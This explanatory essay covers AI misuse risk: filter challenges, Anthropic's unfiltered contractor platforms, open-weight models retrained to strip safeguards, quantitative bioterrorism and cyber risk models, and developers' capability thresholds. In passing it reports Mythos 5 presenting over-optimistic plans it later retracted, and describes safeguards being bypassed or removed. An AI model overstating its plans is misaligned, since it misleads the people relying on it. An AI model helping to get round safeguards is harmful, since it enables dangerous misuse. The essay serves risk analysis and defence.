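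The challenge is good evidence that filters make sustained help much harder to get. It is less reassuring about attacks that need only one or two answers, since hundreds of people got that many. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against such attacks but considered them less likely, because it expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The filters it deployed were also smaller than the ones in the challenge and were set to block fewer innocent requests, so they may have been easier to get past.

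The U.S. AI Safety Institute had warned a few months earlier that safeguards were often brittle and that few techniques existed for judging them under real-world conditions. Protection also varies between harms, so a filter that works against biological weapons might not stop requests for help with other kinds of attack. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks at its investigators' request. The plans included mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. Carrying out an attack takes more than a viable plan, but terrorists are interested in using AI. Former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told Juelich that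 the group had begun using it years ago.

Monitoring is even harder to evaluate. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). But the company can ban people for breaking any of its rules, including the one about which countries they may use Claude from, so the total doesn't measure how much dangerous misuse it stopped. Some banned users also come back. The Associated Press (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it had blocked every malicious activity it identified for its September threat report. Estimating residual risk would also require knowing how many it had failed to identify.

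### 133 million unfiltered chats

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that none of its biological filters had run on the platforms its contractors used to chat with its models and rate the answers. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

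One internal setting turned off both the blocking and the logging, so two safeguards failed together. A third safeguard, the vetting of contractors, was weak. Anthropic manually vetted the customers it exempted from the filters, but it relied on outside vendors to vet contractors. It later found that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the lower tier of attacker in its own scheme, and that a threat actor could probably have been hired at one of them.

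Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

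This is fairly strong evidence about the 62 transcripts and weaker evidence about the red-teaming. If staff drew their 30 from the 378 flagged transcripts, and three of the 378 had been malicious, they would have had about a 78% chance of missing all three. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, which fits its belief that a novice would need prolonged help.

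Even so, Anthropic corrected its February risk report, which had not considered the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low" rather than "very low". It also concluded that other, unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought. In April, for example, an outside tip revealed that a few contractors were using models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then it had lasted several weeks.

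A small gap in coverage can matter more than the quality of the filter. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful attempts wherever it runs, but 5% of attempts come through a channel it doesn't cover. About 6% of all attempts then succeed, and more than four-fifths of those come through the unprotected channel. Improving the filter would hardly help, so a developer would do better to list every route to the model, including those its own staff and suppliers use.

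In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found the document moderately reassuring overall, because the blogger had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to admit to all of them. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may have avoided such gaps, or may not have looked for them.

### Open-weight models

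Anthropic could close its gap because the models were still running on systems it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option. According to Princeton Engineering (2024), when people used a closed Microsoft model to make fake nude images of Taylor Swift, the flaw was quickly fixed, but nobody can do the same for an open model used to make such images, because users have their own copies and can remove the protections.

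Many people remove the safeguards from open-weight AI models. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, that had been retrained specifically to remove safeguards. Most of the people who do this may have no interest in weapons, but a threat actor can download the same models and use them without being monitored.

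Open release also has benefits. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) credit open-weight models with enabling breakthrough research and giving more people access to powerful tools. They reject a simple choice between open and closed. Developers' main safeguard before release is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a user who removes the model's refusals can get less of that material from it.

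Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, tried this in October 2026. British and American government institutes had tested its earlier model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyber attacks from the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gave these results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

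| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the attack material doubled the share of tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved more than twice as many as K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more training in coding and many other fields. One explanation is that much of the skill needed to attack software is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve, so removing the attack material could take away only part of what the extra training added.

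Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own account it succeeded, because the released version did not beat DeepSeek's model, though the uncut version would have. The marginal risk therefore looks small when the baseline is DeepSeek's model, but large when it is K3.

Safeguards built into a model may not last. Casper estimated that careful selection of training data makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering, but that even the best current techniques withstand only a small amount of hostile retraining. That may be enough to stop a casual user, but it would do less against a group with some money and a machine-learning engineer.

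### Where defence belongs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream of the model, where attackers try to use its output. Their main reason is that harm depends on context, which a model often lacks. A model asked to write a polite email about an unpaid invoice can't tell whether the sender is a supplier or a fraudster, but the recipient's email service can at least check where the message came from and where its links lead. Anthropic's biology cases, in which requests alone did not reveal the scientists' intentions, give this argument some support.

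Another reason to focus downstream is that capable models are becoming cheaper to build. As more people build them, a government would struggle to supervise them all, even if the public wanted it to. Princeton Engineering similarly argued that image generators have become so cheap to train and run that there are too many potential offenders to police.

One reason to put safeguards on the model is that downstream defences are slow and uneven. A developer can often change a filter for all its customers within days, whereas thousands of councils and water companies have to install their own updates. Even a fast vaccine against a new virus takes months. A provider may also have context from earlier requests, so if a novice's weapons project takes weeks of questions, monitoring gives the provider many chances to detect it.

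Access limits and safeguards on closed models may delay misuse by only a few months, since Casper put open-weight models just that far behind closed ones. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it, for example to repair software before attackers have equally good tools for finding its flaws.

Each side's argument is stronger for some harms than for others. In cyber security, the case for downstream defences is strong because defenders can repair the target and many of the attackers Britain's NCSC described in November were using cheap open models that no provider could monitor. For biological attacks, DNA screening is a valuable downstream defence, but one failure could do so much damage that even a model filter that misses some dangerous requests is probably worth its drawbacks.

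### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and work out what would have caused the failure. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Casper and colleagues at Harvard and elsewhere, uses this method to trace how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a terrorist attack. It therefore treats defence as a job for all three. The cases above suggest the kinds of choices each group faces. Moonshot decided what to leave out of its training, Hugging Face decides whether to host models that people have stripped of safeguards, and the British government could make DNA screening compulsory.

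The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Casper explained the reasoning to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. He and his colleagues count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds they took from existing AI laws. He expected the first major attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, the dangers that companies and government institutes already worry about most. He also thought it would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

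A bombing could prove the first prediction wrong, because it could easily injure more than 50 people, and the Government Accountability Office found a month later that leading chatbots would help to plan one. The second prediction is harder to test, because almost any closed model that had helped with an attack would look poorly safeguarded afterwards. It would be easier to test if someone rated the safeguards of the main closed models beforehand.

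## Putting numbers on the risk

Some researchers have used the formula for expected harm to estimate misuse risk in deaths or dollars a year. Nobody has measured some of the factors in the formula, so the researchers have to rely partly on judgement.

Two models from 2025 show how researchers deal with this. One covers a single kind of biological attack, and the other covers nine kinds of cyber attack. Both rely on expert elicitation and Monte Carlo sampling, which analysts in other fields have long used to study rare disasters.

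### Collecting and combining guesses

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes expert elicitation as a formal way of collecting experts' judgements and turning them into probabilities. In a common version, each expert first works alone and gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values. The experts then compare answers and reasons, and each answers again. Working alone at first makes it harder for one confident speaker to sway everyone, while the discussion helps people correct misunderstandings. The organisers combine the final answers without requiring the experts to agree.

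This produces a range for each factor. Multiplying all the low ends together to get a low estimate, and all the high ends to get a high one, would exaggerate the uncertainty. If six independent factors each have a 5% chance of falling below their low end, the chance that all six do is one in 64 million.

In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer picks a random value for each factor, favoring likelier values, and multiplies the values together. It might do this 100,000 times and sort the results. The middle result is the median, and the results about 5,000 places from each end mark a 90% range. The method shows what the guesses imply when combined, but it can't correct a bad guess.

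### Righetti's model of lone attackers

In the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. "Lone" includes groups of up to five people who don't take orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. An epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. The model excludes states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and non-contagious weapons, so Righetti suggested treating the result as a lower bound on AI's total biological risk.

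The model has six factors. Righetti estimated the first four separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else with enough money to buy the equipment.

| Factor | Doctorates / graduates / others, without AI help | Main evidence | Strength of evidence, according to Righetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | US figures on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world | High |
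| Success in the laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | Surveys and interviews of experts | Low |
| Success outside the laboratory | 65% / 26% / 26% | Past terrorist plots and other crimes | Medium |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | Past plots, other rare violence and surveys | Low |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% for all | Published research and private talks with experts | Low |
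| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million for all | Natural epidemics | High |

Laboratory success depends partly on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimated that of those willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months and only 4% for two years. He drew on terrorist cases and a survey of 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. As a rough check, he looked at how long people keep up diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Survey respondents gave graduates a very low chance of success at three months and a much better one after a year. AI would therefore have to make beginners much faster to help the many who give up early.

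To succeed outside the laboratory, an attacker must obtain materials, avoid the police and release the virus. In one database, 10 of 48 lone attempts to obtain a biological weapon had succeeded. Righetti took his lower limit from plots to kill American presidents since the Second World War, where two of 32 injured the target, and his upper limit from sophisticated heists, where 18 of 23 succeeded. He then raised his estimate because someone able to do the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average plotter. The report's summary tables mistakenly label these success rates as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, and one table gives 33% instead of 26%.

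The number of attempts is especially uncertain. Past cases suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year among graduates, while the rate of assassination attempts on American presidents suggested 0.1. Righetti chose 0.03. Public records may also miss most plots. They show about eight American incidents involving one poison this century, but some specialists felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison.

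### The assumed effect of AI

Righetti then asked what would happen if a future AI system passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, 11% of science graduates with access to the system would be able to make a known virus within three months, compared with 1% of those without it. In the second, graduates using the system would write attack plans that a panel of judges scored 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in RAND's earlier planning study.

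To represent such a system, Righetti raised the laboratory success rate to 11% for graduates, doubled it for people with doctorates, and raised it to 1% for everyone else. He doubled the number of attempts per million among the two less expert groups because an easier attack might tempt more people. He left the success rate outside the laboratory unchanged, reasoning that better planning would help but the people who got that far would be less exceptional than before.

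The table gives medians with 90% ranges. Righetti's figures assume that nobody has added safeguards.

| Estimate | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out such an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
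| Reviewers' annual probability | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Reviewers' expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

An annual probability of 0.15% means about one epidemic every 670 years on average, and 1.0% means one every 100 years, so the actual toll in most years would be zero.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the probability only sevenfold, because biologists with doctorates are the most likely to attempt an attack and the number of them able to carry one out only doubles. The sevenfold rise also depends on the assumption that more people would try, which a laboratory trial can't test. Multiplying out Righetti's central values suggests that, without this assumption, the probability would rise about fourfold.

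The 2025 laboratory trial of novices found no increase in completion rates with AI, so the models of that time probably did not meet the first test. However, 6.6% of the participants without AI completed the central tasks, well above Righetti's 1% for graduates. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the trial's tasks only imitated making a virus and Righetti's figure includes people who soon give up. But the gap suggests that the risk without AI may be higher than he assumed.

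Righetti then modelled an AI system that also helps someone find a more dangerous virus. That help raised expected deaths to 52,000 a year but the annual probability to only 1.3%, because most of the extra harm comes from deadlier epidemics.

### Why the medians don't multiply

Righetti put the annual chance of an attack without AI help at about 1%, and the chance that such an attack causes an epidemic at about 20%. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, slightly more than the reported 0.15%. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, nearly twice the reported 2,000.

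Most of the second gap arises because 2.5 million is a mean, while 2,000 is a median. A few enormous epidemics pull the mean up. Righetti's 90% range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If the possible death tolls follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for quantities with a long upper tail, the median epidemic in that range kills about one million people. Multiplying by one million instead of 2.5 million gives 1,500 deaths a year, closer to the reported 2,000.

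The medians for separate groups don't necessarily add up to the median for the total, either. Righetti's median estimates of the annual chance of an attack were 0.35% for people with doctorates, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for others. These add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three groups together was 1%. The combined median is higher because the total risk is high if even one group is much more dangerous than its median suggests.

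The choice between medians and means affects what a government would conclude. If the simulated results also follow a log-normal curve, the mean without AI help would be about 9,000 deaths a year, more than four times the median. The mean is usually the right figure for comparing this risk with other causes of death because it fully accounts for rare catastrophes. Righetti valued the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, but that figure is based on medians, and using means would probably make it much larger.

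### What the reviewers changed

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in spring 2025. Righetti chose experts who had published differing views. Each reviewer estimated the factors, saw the overall answer they implied and could then give a different one. The reviewers' median estimates were close to Righetti's for the case without AI help and somewhat lower for the case with it.

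The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers had already seen Righetti's own estimates in a draft, and people often stay close to a number they have seen. The reviewers also disagreed more than the medians suggest, and for some factors one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

The six experts alone saw a smaller effect on deaths. Their median annual probability rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. The median answer may come from a different person each time, and with only six people, one changed answer can move it a lot. Even so, anyone who quotes Righetti's sevenfold increase should mention that the experts' probability only tripled.

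### SaferAI's nine cyber models

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyber attack. The attackers range from a leading state's spies to an amateur who diverts a company's payments. Other scenarios include extortion with stolen data, ransomware and sabotage of electricity companies.

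Each model uses the four factors in the formula for expected harm. Murray and colleagues broke the probability of success down into steps, all of which an attacker must complete. They measured only economic damage, in dollars, although sabotage can also kill people.

The estimates started from baselines in which attackers get no significant help from AI. The data came from sources such as police forces, government agencies and security companies, and mostly covered the previous two or three years. An expert checked each baseline. The data have large gaps because victims often keep attacks quiet and attackers seldom publicise their failures.

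To estimate AI's effect, the researchers used Cybench, a set of practice hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that people had found and reported for a reward. They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty. They then asked experts to estimate how many people would attack, how often each step would succeed, and how much damage would follow if attackers had an AI able to solve a particular task and all the easier ones. The answers link benchmark scores to the factors, so someone can update the risk estimate when a new AI system gets a higher score.

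Asking experts for estimates takes a lot of their time. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Organisers also need to check the answers. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

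Experts in the discussion disagreed about how many new attackers AI would create. Some thought the main obstacle to joining a ransomware gang was social, because established gangs want newcomers with a reputation or a deposit, and AI can't supply either. Others expected newcomers to work without a gang. Evidence from police or criminal forums might settle this, but better hacking benchmarks wouldn't.

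### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented specialists. A human expert then looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

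The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps only because one AI system wrote all five sets of answers. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, which makes no sense if it can do everything the weaker one can.

Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also worried that using simulated experts was a new and unproven method. But the participants strongly wanted to test it, because few people know both AI and a field such as virology, and the time of those who do is expensive.

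### Seven scenarios with higher risk

Murray and colleagues ran Monte Carlo sampling on the answers, drawing all the values in each round from a single expert so that a pessimist's guesses were not mixed with an optimist's. They found that the AI of autumn 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing, in which deceptive messages trick people into giving attackers access or money. AI could help an amateur write personalised emails and gather information about victims.

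Expected damage fell in the two remaining scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues noted that the drop might also have occurred because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, leaving less room for extreme losses.

A narrower range can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a one-in-ten chance of costing $20 million. The mean is $2.9 million. If an estimator forgets the extreme case, the mean drops to $1 million, even though AI hasn't made anyone safer. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers.

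No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a lack of equipment would limit how often attackers tried. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026 casts some doubt on this, although Britain's NCSC did not say whether existing attackers or new ones were responsible.

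The AI systems and benchmarks that SaferAI used are now out of date. Its "state of the art" was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and an OpenAI system that solved 12.5% of the tasks on BountyBench. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in every run. Murray and colleagues also modelled an AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks, and found substantially higher risk. That case is probably a better guide to the present than their "state of the art" case. However, once AI can solve every task in a benchmark, the benchmark can't be used to estimate how further progress would change the risk.

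### Disruption of infrastructure

Two of the nine scenarios involved disrupting electricity supplies, one at a regional company with about 500,000 customers and the other at a company serving seven to nine million customers in several American states. The attackers were highly capable organisations, one level below the leading nation-states.

Expected damage rose in both scenarios with the AI of 2025, and rose further with an AI that could solve every benchmark task. For the larger company, the simulated experts consistently wrote that existing AI couldn't meaningfully help with sophisticated attacks, but they expected the more capable AI to do so. As AI improved, the number of attackers choosing large targets grew relative to the number choosing small ones, but successful attacks increased less against large targets. AI might therefore lead more groups to attack a large utility without helping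 many of them succeed.

These results are even more tentative than those of the other models, because no panel of human experts estimated AI's effect on infrastructure attacks. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI can operate industrial equipment, and power companies have suffered few successful attacks from which to estimate a baseline.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* concludes that AI's effect on the risk of the most capable states launching an attack that causes $100 billion in damage is unclear. These states may already be able to carry one out, but fear of retaliation or escalation appears to restrain them outside open conflict. Less skilled attackers might feel less restraint, but an AI that enabled them to do so much damage would probably pose more serious dangers elsewhere. GovAI considers attacks causing $10 billion in damage easier to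 carry out and more useful to plan for.

### Rare events and adversaries who adapt

Forecasts of rare events are very hard to check. If Righetti's estimate of 0.15% a year is right, the chance of going 20 years without such an epidemic is about 97%. At 1% a year, it is still about 82%. Twenty years without one would therefore hardly distinguish between his two central estimates, although it would be evidence against the 13% at the top of his range.

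Cyber forecasts are easier to check because attacks are common. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports an expert survey about worms, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. When experts assumed that an AI able to enable such attacks was widely available in 2026, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small. The forecast also applies only if such an AI is widely available, so a year without a costly worm would not prove the experts wrong.

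Attackers' ability to respond to defences is a more basic problem. Reinforcing one pipe in a nuclear plant doesn't make another part fail, but a criminal who finds one company well protected may try its supplier. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that they modelled attackers' use of AI in detail but not how defenders would respond. They also assumed that attackers had full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, which good safeguards might prevent. For both reasons the models may overstate future losses, though they can't include kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

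In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about this work, someone defending the post accepted that loss of control differs greatly from nuclear accidents. They were less sure that cyber attacks do, because analysts can at least describe plausible ways such attacks could cause harm. That seems fair for familiar crimes such as ransomware, but it is less convincing for a scenario that depends on how a government would behave in a war.

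### Judgement and false precision

Both models depend heavily on judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper from SaferAI, warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely publicised failure and too little to more common dangers. A formal procedure doesn't remove such biases, particularly if all the experts have read the same news.

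Precise figures can also hide wide uncertainty. The model's estimate of 981,000 capable people has a 90% range from about 200,000 to nearly five million. The ranges given by Righetti's reviewers widened as the calculation went on, covering about a factor of ten for the number of people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact numbers for decisions.

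Another objection is that the detailed calculation may be unnecessary. A LessWrong critic of SaferAI's work guessed that researchers would do better to ask experts directly about the outcome. Righetti asked reviewers to estimate the factors and then give an overall answer. Several gave answers that differed from what their own factors implied, but the group's answers stayed close to the model's. This suggests that breaking the question into factors didn't distort their views much, though it doesn't show that either answer was accurate.

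The main argument for numbers is that they show where people disagree. Two specialists may both call a risk "low but serious" while one means once in 50 years and the other once in 5,000. If each estimates Righetti's six factors, they may find that they agree about laboratory work and differ only about how many people would attempt an attack. They would then know to ask an intelligence agency rather than run another laboratory trial. Righetti put an interactive version of the model online so that readers could enter their own assumptions.

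Numbers also show which assumptions matter most. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempts rise to one per million people a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. Someone describing the risk in words could easily notice each change but miss how much worse they are together.

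These are good reasons to publish estimates, but they don't make the totals reliable. Righetti's sevenfold increase is more reliable, since it would stay the same even if he had overestimated the number of attempts in every group by a factor of ten. But a mistake about AI's effect, such as how many more people would try because of it, would change the increase directly.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, uses Bayesian networks, as SaferAI did. These are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events linked to it, so new evidence about one part can change the estimate for the whole. The paper's case study is phishing, a sensible place to start because phishing is common enough for researchers to compare forecasts with what happens.

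## The thresholds and rules that use the category

Most AI developers decide whether to release a model using capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer has to take extra precautions. They seldom base the decision on estimates of yearly deaths or financial losses. The developer tests the model against the threshold. If the model has crossed it, or the developer can't rule that out, safeguards have to be in place before release.

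A risk threshold limits expected harm instead. In the earlier invented example, a model adds $20 million of damage a year without safeguards and about $2 million with them. Under a $5 million limit, the developer could release the model only with the safeguards. A capability test would give the same result with or without the safeguards, because filters and bans don't change what the underlying model can do. Someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

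Risk thresholds are closer to what the public cares about, but applying them requires figures that nobody has measured, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Developers can test what a model can do, so they use capability thresholds as a substitute.

Harm-based limits also appear in proposals for legislation. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft from Anthropic that Politico obtained. The draft's trigger would be either more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures set a threshold for severity but not for likelihood, so officials would also have to decide how probable such a disaster must be before they act.

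### Three companies' thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum has described an emerging consensus among AI companies on a core biosafety threshold. The main companies use similar wording for models that help beginners, but differ on new weapons and cyber attacks. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

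| Developer | Known chemical and biological weapons | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | No threshold in this policy |
| OpenAI | High: it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | High: it removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations. Critical: it can attack well-defended systems by itself |
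| Google DeepMind | One level for all such weapons, plus radiological and nuclear ones: "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No separate level | One level, with the same standard of harm |

Google DeepMind's wording mixes the two kinds of threshold. Its thresholds depend on how much harm the model's help would add, so its staff have to make assumptions about attackers as well as test the model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are closer to what a test can measure.

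OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds against fixed baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release therefore doesn't make a new model seem less dangerous under these thresholds, although both companies may consider competitors when they choose precautions.

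Anthropic has no cyber threshold, which is surprising given how many attackers have used its models. The blogger thezvi understood the reason to be that cyber attacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but still found the omission odd. Anthropic does apply cyber safeguards. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

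### The finding on Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the early summer of 2026. In the accompanying report, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the threshold for known weapons, though it said that whether the model had done so was "difficult to say with full confidence". The tests suggested that the model could save even experts substantial time. A definite answer would have changed little, because Anthropic had already applied the same precautions to several earlier models.

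The novel-weapons threshold was harder to judge. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In February the company had judged that its best model at the time could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new weapons. It now thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up such groups and materially improve their chances of success.

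The strongest evidence that a threshold had been crossed came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

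Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but there were only six teams, and if all had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance. Every team also had the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

The evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold came mostly from experts who questioned it or worked with it. The model rarely produced ideas the experts considered new, and it continued with plans after identifying flaws in them. It also presented optimistic plans that it had to revise or retract when questioned. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not check whether the model's biological designs would work, and it gave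 less weight to impressive test scores because AI often performs worse in real work.

As a precaution, the company nevertheless gave Fable 5 new filters that restrict advanced biological research, and passed blocked requests in its consumer apps to a less capable model. It also began a programme to give vetted researchers access to what the filters block. It rated the remaining catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

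### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

The result depended partly on a recent change in the threshold. Until 26 May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. That day, shortly before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is currently the main barrier. Anthropic (2026) said the change would "better track the threat model of concern".

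If a model raised a well-funded team's chance of developing a new weapon from 2% to 6%, that would surely count as significant help. But if the team still had to recruit a world-leading specialist to finish the work, the model would not have substituted for one and would fall below the new threshold.

The old wording may well have covered Anthropic's current models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepted in its August risk report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but found that they did not meet the new threshold. thezvi objected that the new wording covers only the replacement of scarce expertise, not other ways a model could help produce such weapons.

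There is a reasonable case for the new wording, because "significantly" is vague, and a good search engine might significantly help a team of biologists. Replacing a rare specialist is a more definite standard, and it concerns the obstacle Anthropic thinks matters most. Anthropic also seems to have widened its concern. In February it described the threat as weapons that could cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, whereas the current policy covers events comparable to the pandemic or worse.

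The timing is still awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the test just as its models were getting close to meeting it. The change probably made little difference to Fable 5's filters. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request if a model crosses the threshold, and the new filters did much the same.

Whether Mythos 5 crossed the threshold may have mattered more for security. For models above the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect model weights well enough to stop well-resourced attackers, though it does not promise to do this alone. It conceded that a determined and sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. If Anthropic had found that the model crossed the threshold, its security would clearly have fallen short of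 its own recommendation.

### Why uncertain results favour "not crossed"

Nobody can ethically test whether a model enables someone to make and use a biological weapon. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this creates a bias toward finding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, which can happen even if everyone is acting in good faith. A developer needs evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but one missing or uncertain step is enough to conclude that it hasn't.

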